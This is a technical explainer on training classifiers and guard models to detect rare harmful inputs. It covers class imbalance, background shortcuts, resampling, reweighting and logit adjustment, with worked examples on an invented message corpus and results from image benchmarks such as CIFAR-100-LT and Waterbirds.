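# Training Detectors of Rare Harmful Inputs: Class Imbalance and Background Shortcuts

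## Why are rare harmful inputs hard to learn?

A detector of harmful inputs is a classifier that decides whether a message, image or conversation is harmful. A detector that checks a language model's prompts or responses is usually called a guard model, and is often itself a fine-tuned language model. Detectors learn from labelled examples, of which few are harmful compared with the number that are harmless (class imbalance). The harmful examples also tend to come from a small number of sources, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the harm (a background shortcut).

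How rare harm is depends on what counts as harmful. OpenAI estimated in October 2025, from an initial analysis, that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and said that this rarity makes such conversations hard to detect and measure. Research datasets contain a larger share of harmful inputs. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labelled malicious, and had seven open-weight language models answer each one. They counted a prompt and its response as harmful only if the response complied with a malicious intent. By that standard, 1,535 of 41,944 pairs (3.66%) were harmful.

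The running example is an invented corpus of 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A gaming forum is the source of 90% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones.

### Class imbalance

Data are long-tailed when a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. The large classes are called head classes and the small ones tail classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Harm detection is the two-class case. In the corpus, "harmless" is the head class with 99,900 examples and "harmful" is the tail class with 100, so the imbalance ratio is 999.

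Accuracy is a poor measure when only about one message in 1,000 is harmful. A detector that flags nothing would be about 99.9% accurate but miss every harmful message.

Training runs into the same arithmetic. Ordinary training minimises the average cross-entropy loss: for each example, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, take the negative of its logarithm, and average over all examples. Consider a classifier that ignores its input and gives every message the same probability q of being harmful. Its average loss on the corpus is

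−0.001 ln q − 0.999 ln(1 − q).

The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and falls to its minimum, 0.0079, at q = 0.001. Almost 99% of the loss is gone before the classifier uses any of the words in the messages.

Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier gives every message the same probability q of being harmful. In training, each message pushes the classifier's output toward the correct label by an amount proportional to the error, which is q for a harmless message and 1 − q for a harmful one. At q = 0.5, the harmless messages together push 999 times as hard as the harmful ones. The two pushes cancel at q = 0.001, where a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

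The operator can easily fix that by lowering the threshold, but this adds no knowledge of what harm looks like, which has to come from just 100 messages. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, similarly distinguish between a bias toward the common (head) classes and having too little data to generalise well on the rare (tail) classes. They trained a small network with ordinary cross-entropy on a long-tailed version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an imbalance ratio of 100. The network correctly classified 99.1% of test images in the most common classes and 0.0% in the rarest. The zero is an extreme case, because training lasted only eight passes over the data and the network had to represent each image with only two numbers. On CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed set of small photographs, the corresponding figures were 65.8% and 8.8%.

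Most of what researchers know about imbalance comes from image benchmarks of this kind, three of which recur. CIFAR-100-LT is made from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each (*MetaSAug*, 2021). Researchers thin the classes along an exponential curve to reach an imbalance ratio of 10, 50 or 100; at a ratio of 100, the smallest class keeps five images. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a sample of 115,800 images from ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes have between five and 1,280 images each, a ratio of 256. iNaturalist 2018 is naturally long-tailed, with 437,500 photographs in 8,142 classes. *The Majority Can Help the Minority* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) gives its ratio as 500, though some papers give 512. All three benchmarks have balanced test sets, with 100, 50 and three images per class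 respectively, so a rare class counts as much as a common one in the overall score. Liu and colleagues also introduced the practice of reporting accuracy separately for many-shot classes (over 100 training examples), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (under 20). ImageNet-LT has 391, 473 and 136 of these respectively, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020).

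With 100 examples, the harmful class in the corpus would rank as medium-shot, but its ratio of 999 is higher than that of any of the three benchmarks. The training data of Mishra and colleagues have a much lower ratio, about 26, and their roughly 1,290 harmful pairs make the class comfortably many-shot. They nevertheless write that plain fine-tuning does not work well on such data, although standard cross-entropy was the best choice for one of their five classifiers. "Harmful" is also a more varied class than "snow goose". If the corpus's 100 harmful messages divide into threats, scams, grooming and several other kinds of harm, each kind may have only a dozen examples.

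The benchmarks rest on the assumption that, within each class, training and test images come from the same distribution, and only the class proportions differ. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*. For a harm detector, it would mean that the harmful messages it encounters in use resemble those in its training set in every respect, including their sources.

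### Background shortcuts

The background, or context, is the part of an input that does not determine its label, such as the scenery behind an object or the forum a message came from. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without defining it, and stops predicting it when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from many fields. In the best-known case, a network recognises cows on grassland but not at the beach.

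Their medical example is closer to harm detection. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. It could then make reasonably good predictions from each hospital's pneumonia rate while learning very little about pneumonia. A moderation classifier can fail in the same way if it learns to identify the forum a post came from and relies on that forum's share of harmful posts.

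A random split into training and test data does not expose a rule based on such a cue, because the cue predicts the label in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed. More data from the same sources does not help by itself, because it has the same biases.

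Detecting a shortcut requires counting examples by background as well as by class. A group is the set of examples that share both a class and a background, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the four groups as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would label about 95% of these 4,795 images correctly.

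Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this set. After one pass over the training data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, roughly what one would expect if the network relied mostly on the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was then 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group, where a coin toss would give 50%. The network had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning much from them about birds. The exact figures may be off because Waterbirds contains a number of wrong labels. ResNet-50 is also an old network, and LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally have better worst-group accuracy, though only when training also balances the classes suitably.

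The running corpus has the same four-group structure:

| | From the gaming forum | From elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

Harmful messages make up 0.89% of the forum messages and 0.011% of the others. A classifier can therefore lower its average loss by 22%, from 0.0079 to 0.0062, by predicting these two rates based on each message's source, without learning anything about the content.

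Neither rate is close to 0.5, so the source alone doesn't trigger a flag here, though it would if both classes were equally common in training. The source still affects the score when combined with other cues. If the detector treats words and source as independent evidence, the words of a message from elsewhere must be 81 times as strong evidence of harm as those of a forum message to get the same score. Suppose the detector catches all 90 harmful forum messages, misses the ten from elsewhere and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.99%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A test set made from a random tenth of the corpus would contain, on average, one of the ten messages that reveal the fault.

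### Where the two problems meet

Imbalance and shortcuts can occur separately. The Waterbirds dataset has a severe shortcut even though it has only 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. But scarcity makes shortcuts more likely, because a few examples cover few contexts. Park and colleagues give the example of a rare class, "snow goose", in which every training image shows the goose standing on grass. In those images, the grass explains the label as well as the goose does.

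Some of this is coincidence. If half of all messages lack a final full stop, whether or not they are harmful, the chance that five harmful examples all lack one is 1 in 32. A text has many incidental features like this. Among 1,000 independent features this common, about 31 would appear in all five examples by chance, and each would look twice as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. With 100 independent examples, the expected number is almost zero.

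The 100 harmful messages in the corpus are unlikely to be independent, however. Chance does not explain why 90 of them come from a forum that supplies a tenth of the harmless traffic. Either the forum contains more harm, or someone searched for harm there, perhaps because a moderator had already collected examples. Messages collected together share slang, topics and dates, so they may be no more useful for ruling out chance correlations than a handful of independent examples. Machine-generated examples can also share features that reflect their source. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open-weights guard model, warns that synthetic training prompts tend to look too clean, and that a classifier trained on them learns the artefacts of generation rather than the safety policy.

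Wan and colleagues looked for a link between scarcity and shortcuts in images. They trained one network on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 and another on its long-tailed version, then compared the networks' class activation maps, which mark the regions of an image that contribute most to a given class's score. The maps agreed closely for common (head) classes but substantially less for rare (tail) classes, which Wan and colleagues interpreted as a drift from the object toward the background. On tail-class images, the long-tailed network's map for the most likely head class was closer to the balanced network's map than its map for the true class was. This supports their interpretation because it suggests that the network could still locate the object but based the rare class's score on other regions.

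The measure is indirect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The balanced network's map is not ground truth, and confusion between similar classes or noise in training can also make two maps differ. In addition, the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT were made by removing images from full classes, so their few remaining images don't share a source as the 90 forum messages did. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that scarcity changes which parts of an image a network relies on, but weaker evidence about examples that share a source, where the effect could well be larger.

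### When context is evidence

Context is sometimes real evidence of harm, and then a detector should use it. "I know where you live" is harmless from a friend returning a jacket but a threat after a week of abuse. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk in ChatGPT conversations can be subtle, scattered over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk. A detector that judged each message alone would miss many of them. Earlier messages that help make the label true are not background in the sense used here.

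The gaming forum is a harder case, because the table looks the same whether the forum attracts harassment or a moderator searched only there. Telling these apart requires knowing how people collected the messages and whether the pattern persists in the traffic that the detector will process. The cue is useless in practice if the pattern came only from how the messages were collected. If the pattern is real, using the cue will improve the average result for as long as the pattern lasts. Even then, the people who wrote the 9,990 harmless forum messages face a stricter standard than everyone else, and people who want to do harm can post somewhere else.

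## How do resampling and reweighting work, and how much do they gain?

The usual remedies for class imbalance either give rare classes more influence during training or correct the classifier's scores for how rare those classes were. Because these methods use only class labels and counts, they treat a harmful message from the gaming forum the same as one from elsewhere. They therefore don't reduce the classifier's reliance on background shortcuts, and oversampling can increase it.

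### Changing the sample

Random oversampling repeats examples of the rare classes until every class is equally common, while undersampling discards examples of the common classes. Undersampling the corpus to equal numbers would leave 100 of its 99,900 harmless messages, too few to cover all the jokes, friendly insults and talk of in-game violence that a detector must learn not to flag. Park and colleagues consider undersampling infeasible when the imbalance is too high. Drawing a new set of 100 harmless messages for each pass avoids much of this loss of variety, but the classifier then trains on the same harmful messages many times.

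Shi and colleagues, in their study of resampling, describe the range between natural and balanced sampling with one rule. If class k has n_k examples, the probability that the next training example comes from class k is

p_k = n_k^q / Σ_j n_j^q,

where q lies between 0 and 1. For one class of 1,000 examples and another of 10, the rule gives:

| q | Share of draws, common class | Share of draws, rare class | Draws per rare example in 1,010 draws |
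|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 9.2 |
| 0 (class-balanced) | 50% | 50% | 50.5 |

In 100,000 draws from the corpus, each harmful message would appear about 500 times at q = 0 and about 31 times at q = 0.5.

Repetition adds no new examples. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique of 2002, tries to create some. It takes a rare example x, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class, picks one of them, x′, and creates a new point on the line between the two:

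x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If two harmful messages have the coordinates (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), λ = 0.25 gives the new point (0.3, 0.7). Sentences can't be sensibly averaged this way, so for text SMOTE has to work on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. According to Park and colleagues, the search for neighbours takes a lot of computation on large image datasets. The new points lie between old ones, so they cannot represent a kind of harm that is missing from the 100 messages.

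### Changing the loss

Reweighting keeps the sample unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by a class weight. With inverse-frequency weights, proportional to 1/n_k, an error on a harmful message in the corpus counts 999 times as much as the same error on a harmless one. On average, this pushes the classifier in the same direction as class-balanced sampling, but the updates vary much more from batch to batch. Training usually updates the classifier after each small batch of examples. With batches of 128 messages drawn at random from the corpus, 88% contain no harmful message, and the rest cause very large updates.

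Effective-number weights are milder. They rest on the idea that the thousandth photograph of a dog adds less than the tenth did. A class of n examples counts as

E(n) = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β)

examples, where β is a constant just below 1, and the class weight is proportional to 1/E(n). With β = 0.999, classes of 1,000 and 10 count as 632 and 9.96, so their weights differ by a factor of 64 instead of 100. The constant matters a great deal when the imbalance is as large as in the corpus. With β = 0.999, a harmful message would weigh about 10 times as much as a harmless one. Park and colleagues set β to (N − 1)/N for N training examples, which for the corpus is 0.99999 and gives a factor of about 630.

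Focal loss ignores class counts and gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct label and γ is often 2. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. The classifier soon gets most harmless messages right, so harmful messages gain relative weight, but so do harmless messages with a wrong label. Focal loss also cancels only part of the imbalance. If a classifier has to give every message the same probability of being harmful, the best value under focal loss with γ = 2 is about 0.07, compared with 0.001 under ordinary cross-entropy and 0.5 if the imbalance were fully cancelled.

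The label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) gives rare classes a wider margin. Before computing the cross-entropy, it subtracts C/n_k^(1/4) from the score of the correct class, where C is a constant and n_k is the number of training examples in that class. The correct class must then outscore the others by a clear distance, and a class of 10 examples gets a margin 3.2 times as wide as a class of 1,000. Rare classes need the wider margin because a boundary close to a few known examples will probably cut off other members of their class. Researchers usually combine LDAM with deferred reweighting (DRW), which keeps all weights equal for most of training and applies class weights only near the end, when the network has learned most of its features.

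### Correcting for the class prior

A classifier's probabilities depend on how well an input fits each class and on how common each class was in training. Bayes' rule separates the two. Let π_k be the share of class k in the training data (its prior), and P(x | k) the probability of input x among the examples of class k. A classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly gives the probability

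P_train(k | x) = π_k P(x | k) / Σ_j π_j P(x | j).

Now suppose that all classes are equally common in the test data, while the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before. The priors cancel, and the correct probability is

P_bal(k | x) = P(x | k) / Σ_j P(x | j).

The corrected probability of class k is proportional to P_train(k | x) / π_k, so on a log scale the correction subtracts log π_k from the score of each class k. The method is called logit adjustment because scores that have not yet been converted to probabilities are called logits.

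The correction can also go into the training loss. Balanced softmax, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, define it, adds log π_k to each score z_k during training only:

loss = −log [ π_y exp(z_y) / Σ_j π_j exp(z_j) ],

where y is the correct class. The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the scores z need to reflect only how well the input fits each class. In use, the classifier relies on z alone.

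For a detector with two classes, adjusting the logits after training only moves the threshold. In the corpus, the adjustment multiplies the odds of harm by 999 for every message, so it doesn't change how the messages rank by suspicion. An operator who already chooses the threshold on separate test data gains nothing from it. With 100 classes, the adjustment can change which class scores highest. Part of the accuracy gained on image benchmarks therefore comes from a correction that a detector's operator can make by moving the threshold. Corrections made during training can do more, because they may change what the network learns.

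Balanced training multiplies the odds of the rare class by the same factor of 999, which inflates its probability. If a message's wording is 99 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones, its odds of being harmful in the corpus are 99 to 999, a probability of 9%. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of both classes, the odds are 99 to 1, a probability of 99%. A message with no evidence either way gets 50% instead of 0.1%. Class-balanced sampling, inverse-frequency weights and balanced softmax all have this effect because they target P_bal. The factor is exact only for an ideal classifier, and real networks' probabilities are often inaccurate even without balancing. An operator who knows the base rate, the share of harmful messages in actual traffic, can reverse the shift with the same formula.

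The derivation and the benchmarks both rely on the assumption that only the class proportions change. If most harmful messages in deployment come from somewhere other than the gaming forum, P(x | harmful) has also changed, and adjusting for class frequency cannot correct that.

### Retraining only the classifier

The earlier layers of a neural network extract features from the input, and the last layer uses them to compute the class scores. Classifier retraining (cRT) rebalances only this last layer. It first trains the whole network on the natural distribution, then freezes the features and trains the last layer again with class-balanced sampling. The second stage takes little compute because the last layer has few weights. In the small network that Terven and colleagues used for CIFAR-100-LT, it has 6,400.

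The argument for doing this is that rebalancing can help the last layer while harming the features. Shi and colleagues' resampling study supports both claims for photographs. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, cRT was more accurate than ordinary training. The two share the same features, so the gain must come from the last layer. cRT was also more accurate than class-balanced sampling throughout training, which balances the last layer too but learns different features. This suggests that balanced sampling made the features worse.

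Terven and colleagues tried cRT on a network already trained with balanced softmax. In the second stage, they sampled all classes equally often but kept the natural class frequencies in the loss. By the derivation above, an ideal classifier would then correct for class frequency twice and favour the rare classes more than a balanced test calls for. Real classifiers tend to score rare classes too low even after one correction, so some overcorrection may help.

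### Gains on CIFAR-100-LT

Most of these methods have published results on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. The next table compares results published in 2022 and 2023 with Terven and colleagues' averages over three runs per method. All the results are for ResNet-32, a small image network. The earlier figures for focal loss and cRT come from Shi and colleagues' resampling study, and the other three come from Park and colleagues.

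| Method | Earlier figure, all classes (%) | 2026 runs, all classes (%) | Many-shot (%) | Medium-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.6 | 37.3 | 65.9 | 36.2 | 9.9 |
| Focal loss | 38.4 | 28.3 | 52.1 | 25.3 | 7.3 |
| LDAM with DRW | 41.7 | 39.8 | 65.5 | 39.6 | 14.4 |
| cRT | 42.3 | 39.6 | 64.7 | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| Balanced softmax | 45.1 | 40.7 | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 |
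| Balanced softmax, then cRT | – | 41.1 | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 |

The gains are real but modest. When Terven and colleagues trained balanced softmax and cross-entropy in the same way, balanced softmax scored 3.4 points higher. The earlier figures show a gain of 6.5 points, but Park and colleagues copied the 45.1% for balanced softmax from another paper and compared it with their own cross-entropy result. The differences between LDAM with DRW, cRT and balanced softmax are about as large as the variation between runs, so we can't choose among them by overall score. Focal loss did not help in either set of results, and the ten-point gap between its two figures is probably due more to the training setup than to the loss.

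LDAM's margin added only 0.6 points to the 41.1% that Park and colleagues got from plain cross-entropy with deferred reweighting. Most of the gain came from applying the class weights late.

Random oversampling lowered accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy fell from 38.6% to 32.3% for cross-entropy (their table misprints this 6.3-point drop as 5.3), and from 41.7% to 32.6% for LDAM with DRW. It fell from 48.6% to 22.6% for RIDE, a network with several branches that specialise in different classes. Shi and colleagues found that class-balanced sampling also lowered accuracy, from 39.1% to 34.1%. Accuracy fell even on the rare (few-shot) classes, from 8.8% to 6.2%.

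CIFAR-100-LT has about 10,850 training images at this ratio, so class-balanced sampling draws each class about 108 times per pass. Each of the five images in the smallest class is then drawn about 22 times per pass, or more than 4,000 times over the 200 passes used by Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues suspect that the network memorises these images and learns less general features for the common classes. Correcting twice might explain why the methods that already compensate for imbalance lost more, although cross-entropy with deferred reweighting also compensates and lost only 5.2 points. The collapse of RIDE remains largely unexplained.

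Oversampling sometimes helps. On ImageNet-LT, Shi and colleagues found that class-balanced sampling raised overall accuracy from 35.0% to 37.6% and few-shot accuracy from 4.7% to 16.7%, but lowered many-shot accuracy by about ten points.

### Head accuracy against tail accuracy

Some trade of this kind is to be expected when two classes overlap, because moving the boundary in favour of the rare class also assigns it some inputs that belong to the common one. In the results for cRT on ImageNet-LT that Park and colleagues reproduce, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 58.8% on many-shot classes, but rose from 33.8% to 44.0% on medium-shot classes and from 5.8% to 26.1% on few-shot classes. Overall accuracy rose from 41.6% to 47.3%. The few-shot classes improved most, but there are only 136 of them, so the far more numerous medium-shot classes contributed more to the overall gain.

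The trade looks good there because the test set is balanced, unlike real traffic. Suppose a rebalanced detector catches 80% of harmful messages instead of 60%, while its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, rises from 80% to 89.5%. But if harmful messages are as rare as they are in the corpus, the detector wrongly flags about 900 more harmless messages for every 20 more harmful ones it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged message, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure.

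Better features can improve accuracy on both common and rare classes. *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the trade-off between them to how training proceeds. In the network examined, the features of the rare classes peaked around pass 120 and then deteriorated, while those of the common classes kept improving. The proposed method saves the network weights that gave each class its best features, groups classes with similar saved weights, and penalises moving away from those weights later in training. It also steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the method reached 67.3% accuracy on many-shot classes and 34.9% on few-shot classes, compared with 65.2% and 9.1% for cross-entropy.

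This was still among the best results for a small network in September 2026. *OFBD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the method as MKP and reports an overall accuracy of 53.21%, against 38.32% for cross-entropy. Adding a technique aimed at backgrounds raises MKP's accuracy to 54.42%. The resampling and reweighting results from 2022 are therefore well below what such a network can achieve.

Most of the improvement, however, comes from balanced contrastive learning, the 2022 method that MKP builds on. It trains a network to give images of the same class similar features while adjusting for class frequency. That method alone reaches 51.9%, and MKP's additions contribute 1.3 points. When Chen and colleagues added the same components to plain cross-entropy, overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 42.8%, but few-shot accuracy rose only from 9.1% to 9.7%. Preserving good features for rare classes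 seems to require a method that already learns them.

In the *OFBD* experiments, the accuracy of balanced contrastive learning falls from 51.8% at an imbalance ratio of 100 to 43.0% at 400. But the smallest classes at 400 have only about one image each, so the drop reflects scarcity as well as imbalance. The corpus has a higher ratio but gives a classifier much more to learn from.

### Pretrained models

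All the CIFAR-100-LT networks above learned from the benchmark's own training images. Detectors today more often start from a large pretrained model, whose training data already covered many of the relevant concepts. For images, pretraining makes a larger difference than any choice of class weights. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) tested CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and this alone outperformed most conventional long-tailed methods on ImageNet-LT. With a new last layer trained on its frozen features, CLIP reached 73.6%, compared with 57.9% for the MKP paper's best ResNet-50 result, which used no pretraining.

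The comparison is somewhat unfair because CLIP's pretraining data probably contained many images of the benchmark's rare classes, so these classes were rare only in the second stage of training. The type of network does not explain the difference, though. CLIP commonly uses a vision transformer for images, and in the *OFBD* experiments, a vision transformer without pretraining reached only 37.5% on ImageNet-LT, less than a ResNet-50.

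Pretraining also seems to narrow the gap between common and rare classes. Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scene photographs, has from five to 4,980 images per class, a ratio of 996, which is almost exactly that of the corpus. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% accuracy on its rare classes after fine-tuning a pretrained model, 2.9 points above the next best method. That is higher than the 48.4% that Shi, Wei and Li got over all classes of the same benchmark by training only a new last layer on CLIP, though the methods differ.

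Fine-tuning can undo some of this advantage. When Shi, Wei and Li fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, accuracy rose on the common classes but fell sharply on the rare ones, even though they used a logit-adjusted loss. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 71.6%, two points lower than with frozen features.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, attributes the drop to a failure of the assumption behind logit adjustment, which is that P(x | k) is the same in training and testing. After full fine-tuning, the features of rare-class training images were distributed differently from those of test images of the same classes, and correcting the prior could not make up for this. Changing only 0.1% to 2% of the weights largely avoided the problem and gave better results than full fine-tuning.

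It is unclear whether pretraining makes rebalancing unnecessary. Shi and colleagues kept the logit-adjusted loss in their own method, so their results reflect the combined effect of pretraining and rebalancing. Simply adding a last layer to CLIP helped mainly the common classes, which suggests that imbalance still matters when the features are good. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same pretrained model with and without the logit adjustment, then compare both the rankings and the accuracy at a fixed threshold.

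The benefit also depends on how closely the rare classes match what the model already knows. On iNaturalist 2018, CLIP without further training distinguished broad groups such as kingdoms and phyla well but identified species poorly. A pretrained language model may similarly recognise an open threat with few examples, yet need many more to learn how a particular platform distinguishes harassment from rough banter.

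## Why can oversampling make a classifier rely on the background?

Oversampling repeats everything about a rare example, including its background. If most rare examples share a background, that background is strongly associated with the rare label in the balanced data. How much a classifier relies on the background depends on the data, the length of training, and whether the backgrounds are balanced as well as the classes.

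### The forum cue after balancing

In the corpus, 90 of the 10,080 forum messages (0.89%) are harmful. To balance the classes by repetition, the training data must include each harmful message 999 times. The forum then supplies 89,910 harmful entries and still only 9,990 harmless ones. In the balanced data, 90% of forum entries are harmful, compared with 10% of entries from elsewhere.

The rule "harmful if it comes from the forum, harmless otherwise" labels 90% of the messages correctly both before and after balancing. Flagging nothing is right 99.9% of the time in the original corpus but only half the time in the balanced one, so the forum rule is the more accurate of the two only after balancing.

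Repeating harmful messages raises the prior odds of harm from 1 to 999 in the original corpus to 1 to 1 in the balanced data, but it doesn't make the source stronger evidence. The forum's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful messages that come from it divided by the share of harmless messages that do, 0.9/0.1 = 9, and repetition changes neither share. If the words of an insult between teammates are twice as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones, and words and source are independent evidence, the odds that the insult is harmful when it appears on the forum are 18 to 999 (1.8%) in the original corpus and 18 to 1 (95%) in the balanced data. When the same insult comes from elsewhere, its odds in the balanced data are 2 to 9 (18%). With a threshold of 0.5, a detector trained on the balanced data would therefore flag the insult on the forum but not elsewhere.

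Raising the threshold would undo this, because balancing multiplied every message's odds of being harmful by the same factor, 999. An ideal classifier would therefore depend on the source no more after oversampling than before. But a network trained on 100 harmful messages is not ideal, and repeating those messages can also change what it learns.

One reason is that repeating examples makes coincidental features look predictive. Suppose that one harmful message and 20 harmless ones contain the same misspelling. In the original corpus, one in 21 messages with the misspelling is harmful. If oversampling repeats the harmful message until it appears 999 times, 999 of the 1,019 entries with the misspelling are harmful, or 98%. The training loss counts each copy as a separate example.

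The other reason is memorisation. The ten harmful messages from elsewhere are the best evidence in the corpus that harm doesn't depend on the forum. They make up 5% of the balanced data, but a large network can memorise ten texts. Once it has, training on them no longer helps it learn what they have in common with the other 90 harmful messages. The 9,990 harmless forum messages are much harder to memorise, so the network should still need to use the words to some extent to classify them. The classifier would then fail mainly on harmful messages from elsewhere.

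Balancing the four groups, instead of the two classes, removes the association with the forum altogether:

| Group | Original corpus | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, forum | 0.09% | 45% | 25% |
| Harmful, elsewhere | 0.01% | 5% | 25% |
| Harmless, forum | 9.99% | 5% | 25% |
| Harmless, elsewhere | 89.91% | 45% | 25% |

### Digits, clothes and photographs

Shi and colleagues proposed that whether class-balanced sampling helps depends on the images' backgrounds. In their experiments, it raised accuracy from 65.8% to 90.8% on long-tailed MNIST, whose digits have plain backgrounds, and from 45.6% to 80.5% on Fashion-LT, a long-tailed set of small pictures of clothing. It lowered accuracy by five percentage points on CIFAR-100-LT, whose photographs contain real scenery.

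Nearly all of the gain on the digits came from the rare classes, whose accuracy rose from 0% to 77.7%, while accuracy on the common digits barely fell. On the clothes, accuracy rose from 0% to 82.8% for the rare classes and from 43.1% to 74.3% for the medium-frequency classes, but fell from 94.7% to 86.6% for the common ones. Class-balanced sampling also did much better on both sets than retraining only the last layer. Since both methods balance the last layer, the sampling must have improved the features, which is the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-100-LT.

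However, the datasets differ in more than their backgrounds. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit, so at an imbalance ratio of 100 the rarest digit keeps about 60. Balanced sampling shows each of those 60 images about 200 times over the eight passes of training. It shows each of the five images in the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT more than 4,000 times. Memorisation of a few images could produce the same contrast between the datasets even if backgrounds had no effect.

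Results on ImageNet-LT don't fit the proposal neatly either. Its photographs have complex backgrounds, yet balanced sampling raised overall accuracy, probably because the gain from a balanced last layer outweighed the harm to the features.

In a fairer test, Shi and colleagues kept the digits of long-tailed MNIST and added a coloured background. Each image in the five common classes got one of ten colours at random, while all images of a given rare class got the same colour. Balanced sampling had helped the rare classes on the plain digits without hurting the common ones, but on the coloured digits it did worse than ordinary sampling and last-layer retraining for both common and rare classes. These results appear only in a graph.

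The calculation for the forum cue also suggests why colour could do this. If each rare digit has its own colour, that colour also appears on a tenth of the images in each common class. Under natural sampling, only about 4% of images in the rarest digit's colour show that digit, compared with two-thirds under balanced sampling. Half of the common-class images have a colour associated with a rare digit, which would explain why performance on the common classes fell too.

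But the coloured set may have differed from the plain control in more than colour. To build the coloured set, Shi and colleagues first flipped each label with probability 1/4, following an earlier coloured-digit dataset. They don't mention flipping labels in the plain control, which appears to be the same long-tailed MNIST as in their other experiments.

If the control had clean labels, label noise is a serious alternative explanation, because a rare class has few correct labels to offset the wrong ones. If the flipped labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the rarest digit would keep about 45 of its 60 images and gain about 410 images of other digits, so nine in ten of its labels would be wrong. If the flips followed class size instead, about a third would be wrong. Balanced sampling repeats these errors, which could lower accuracy on every class even if all the digits were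 grey. Flipping the labels in both sets, or in neither, would show whether label noise explains the result.

Other results from the same study suggest, but don't prove, that oversampling makes the classifier rely on backgrounds. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy fell further the more strongly the sampling favoured rare classes. Activation maps for selected images suggest a mechanism. When people appeared in the training photographs of a rare vehicle, the network trained with balanced sampling also focused on people in photographs of common vehicles. Balanced sampling became beneficial when the backgrounds of rare images were replaced, a method called context-shift augmentation. These results are also compatible with memorisation of the repeated images, since a new background makes each repeat different.

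Repeating examples seems to do less damage when a network has already learned useful features. Shi and colleagues started with a network pretrained without labels on CIFAR-10-LT, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100-LT. Fine-tuning it with balanced sampling gave 72.8% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for ordinary sampling. These photographs have backgrounds too, so oversampling can help even when images contain backgrounds.

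### Balancing classes and balancing groups

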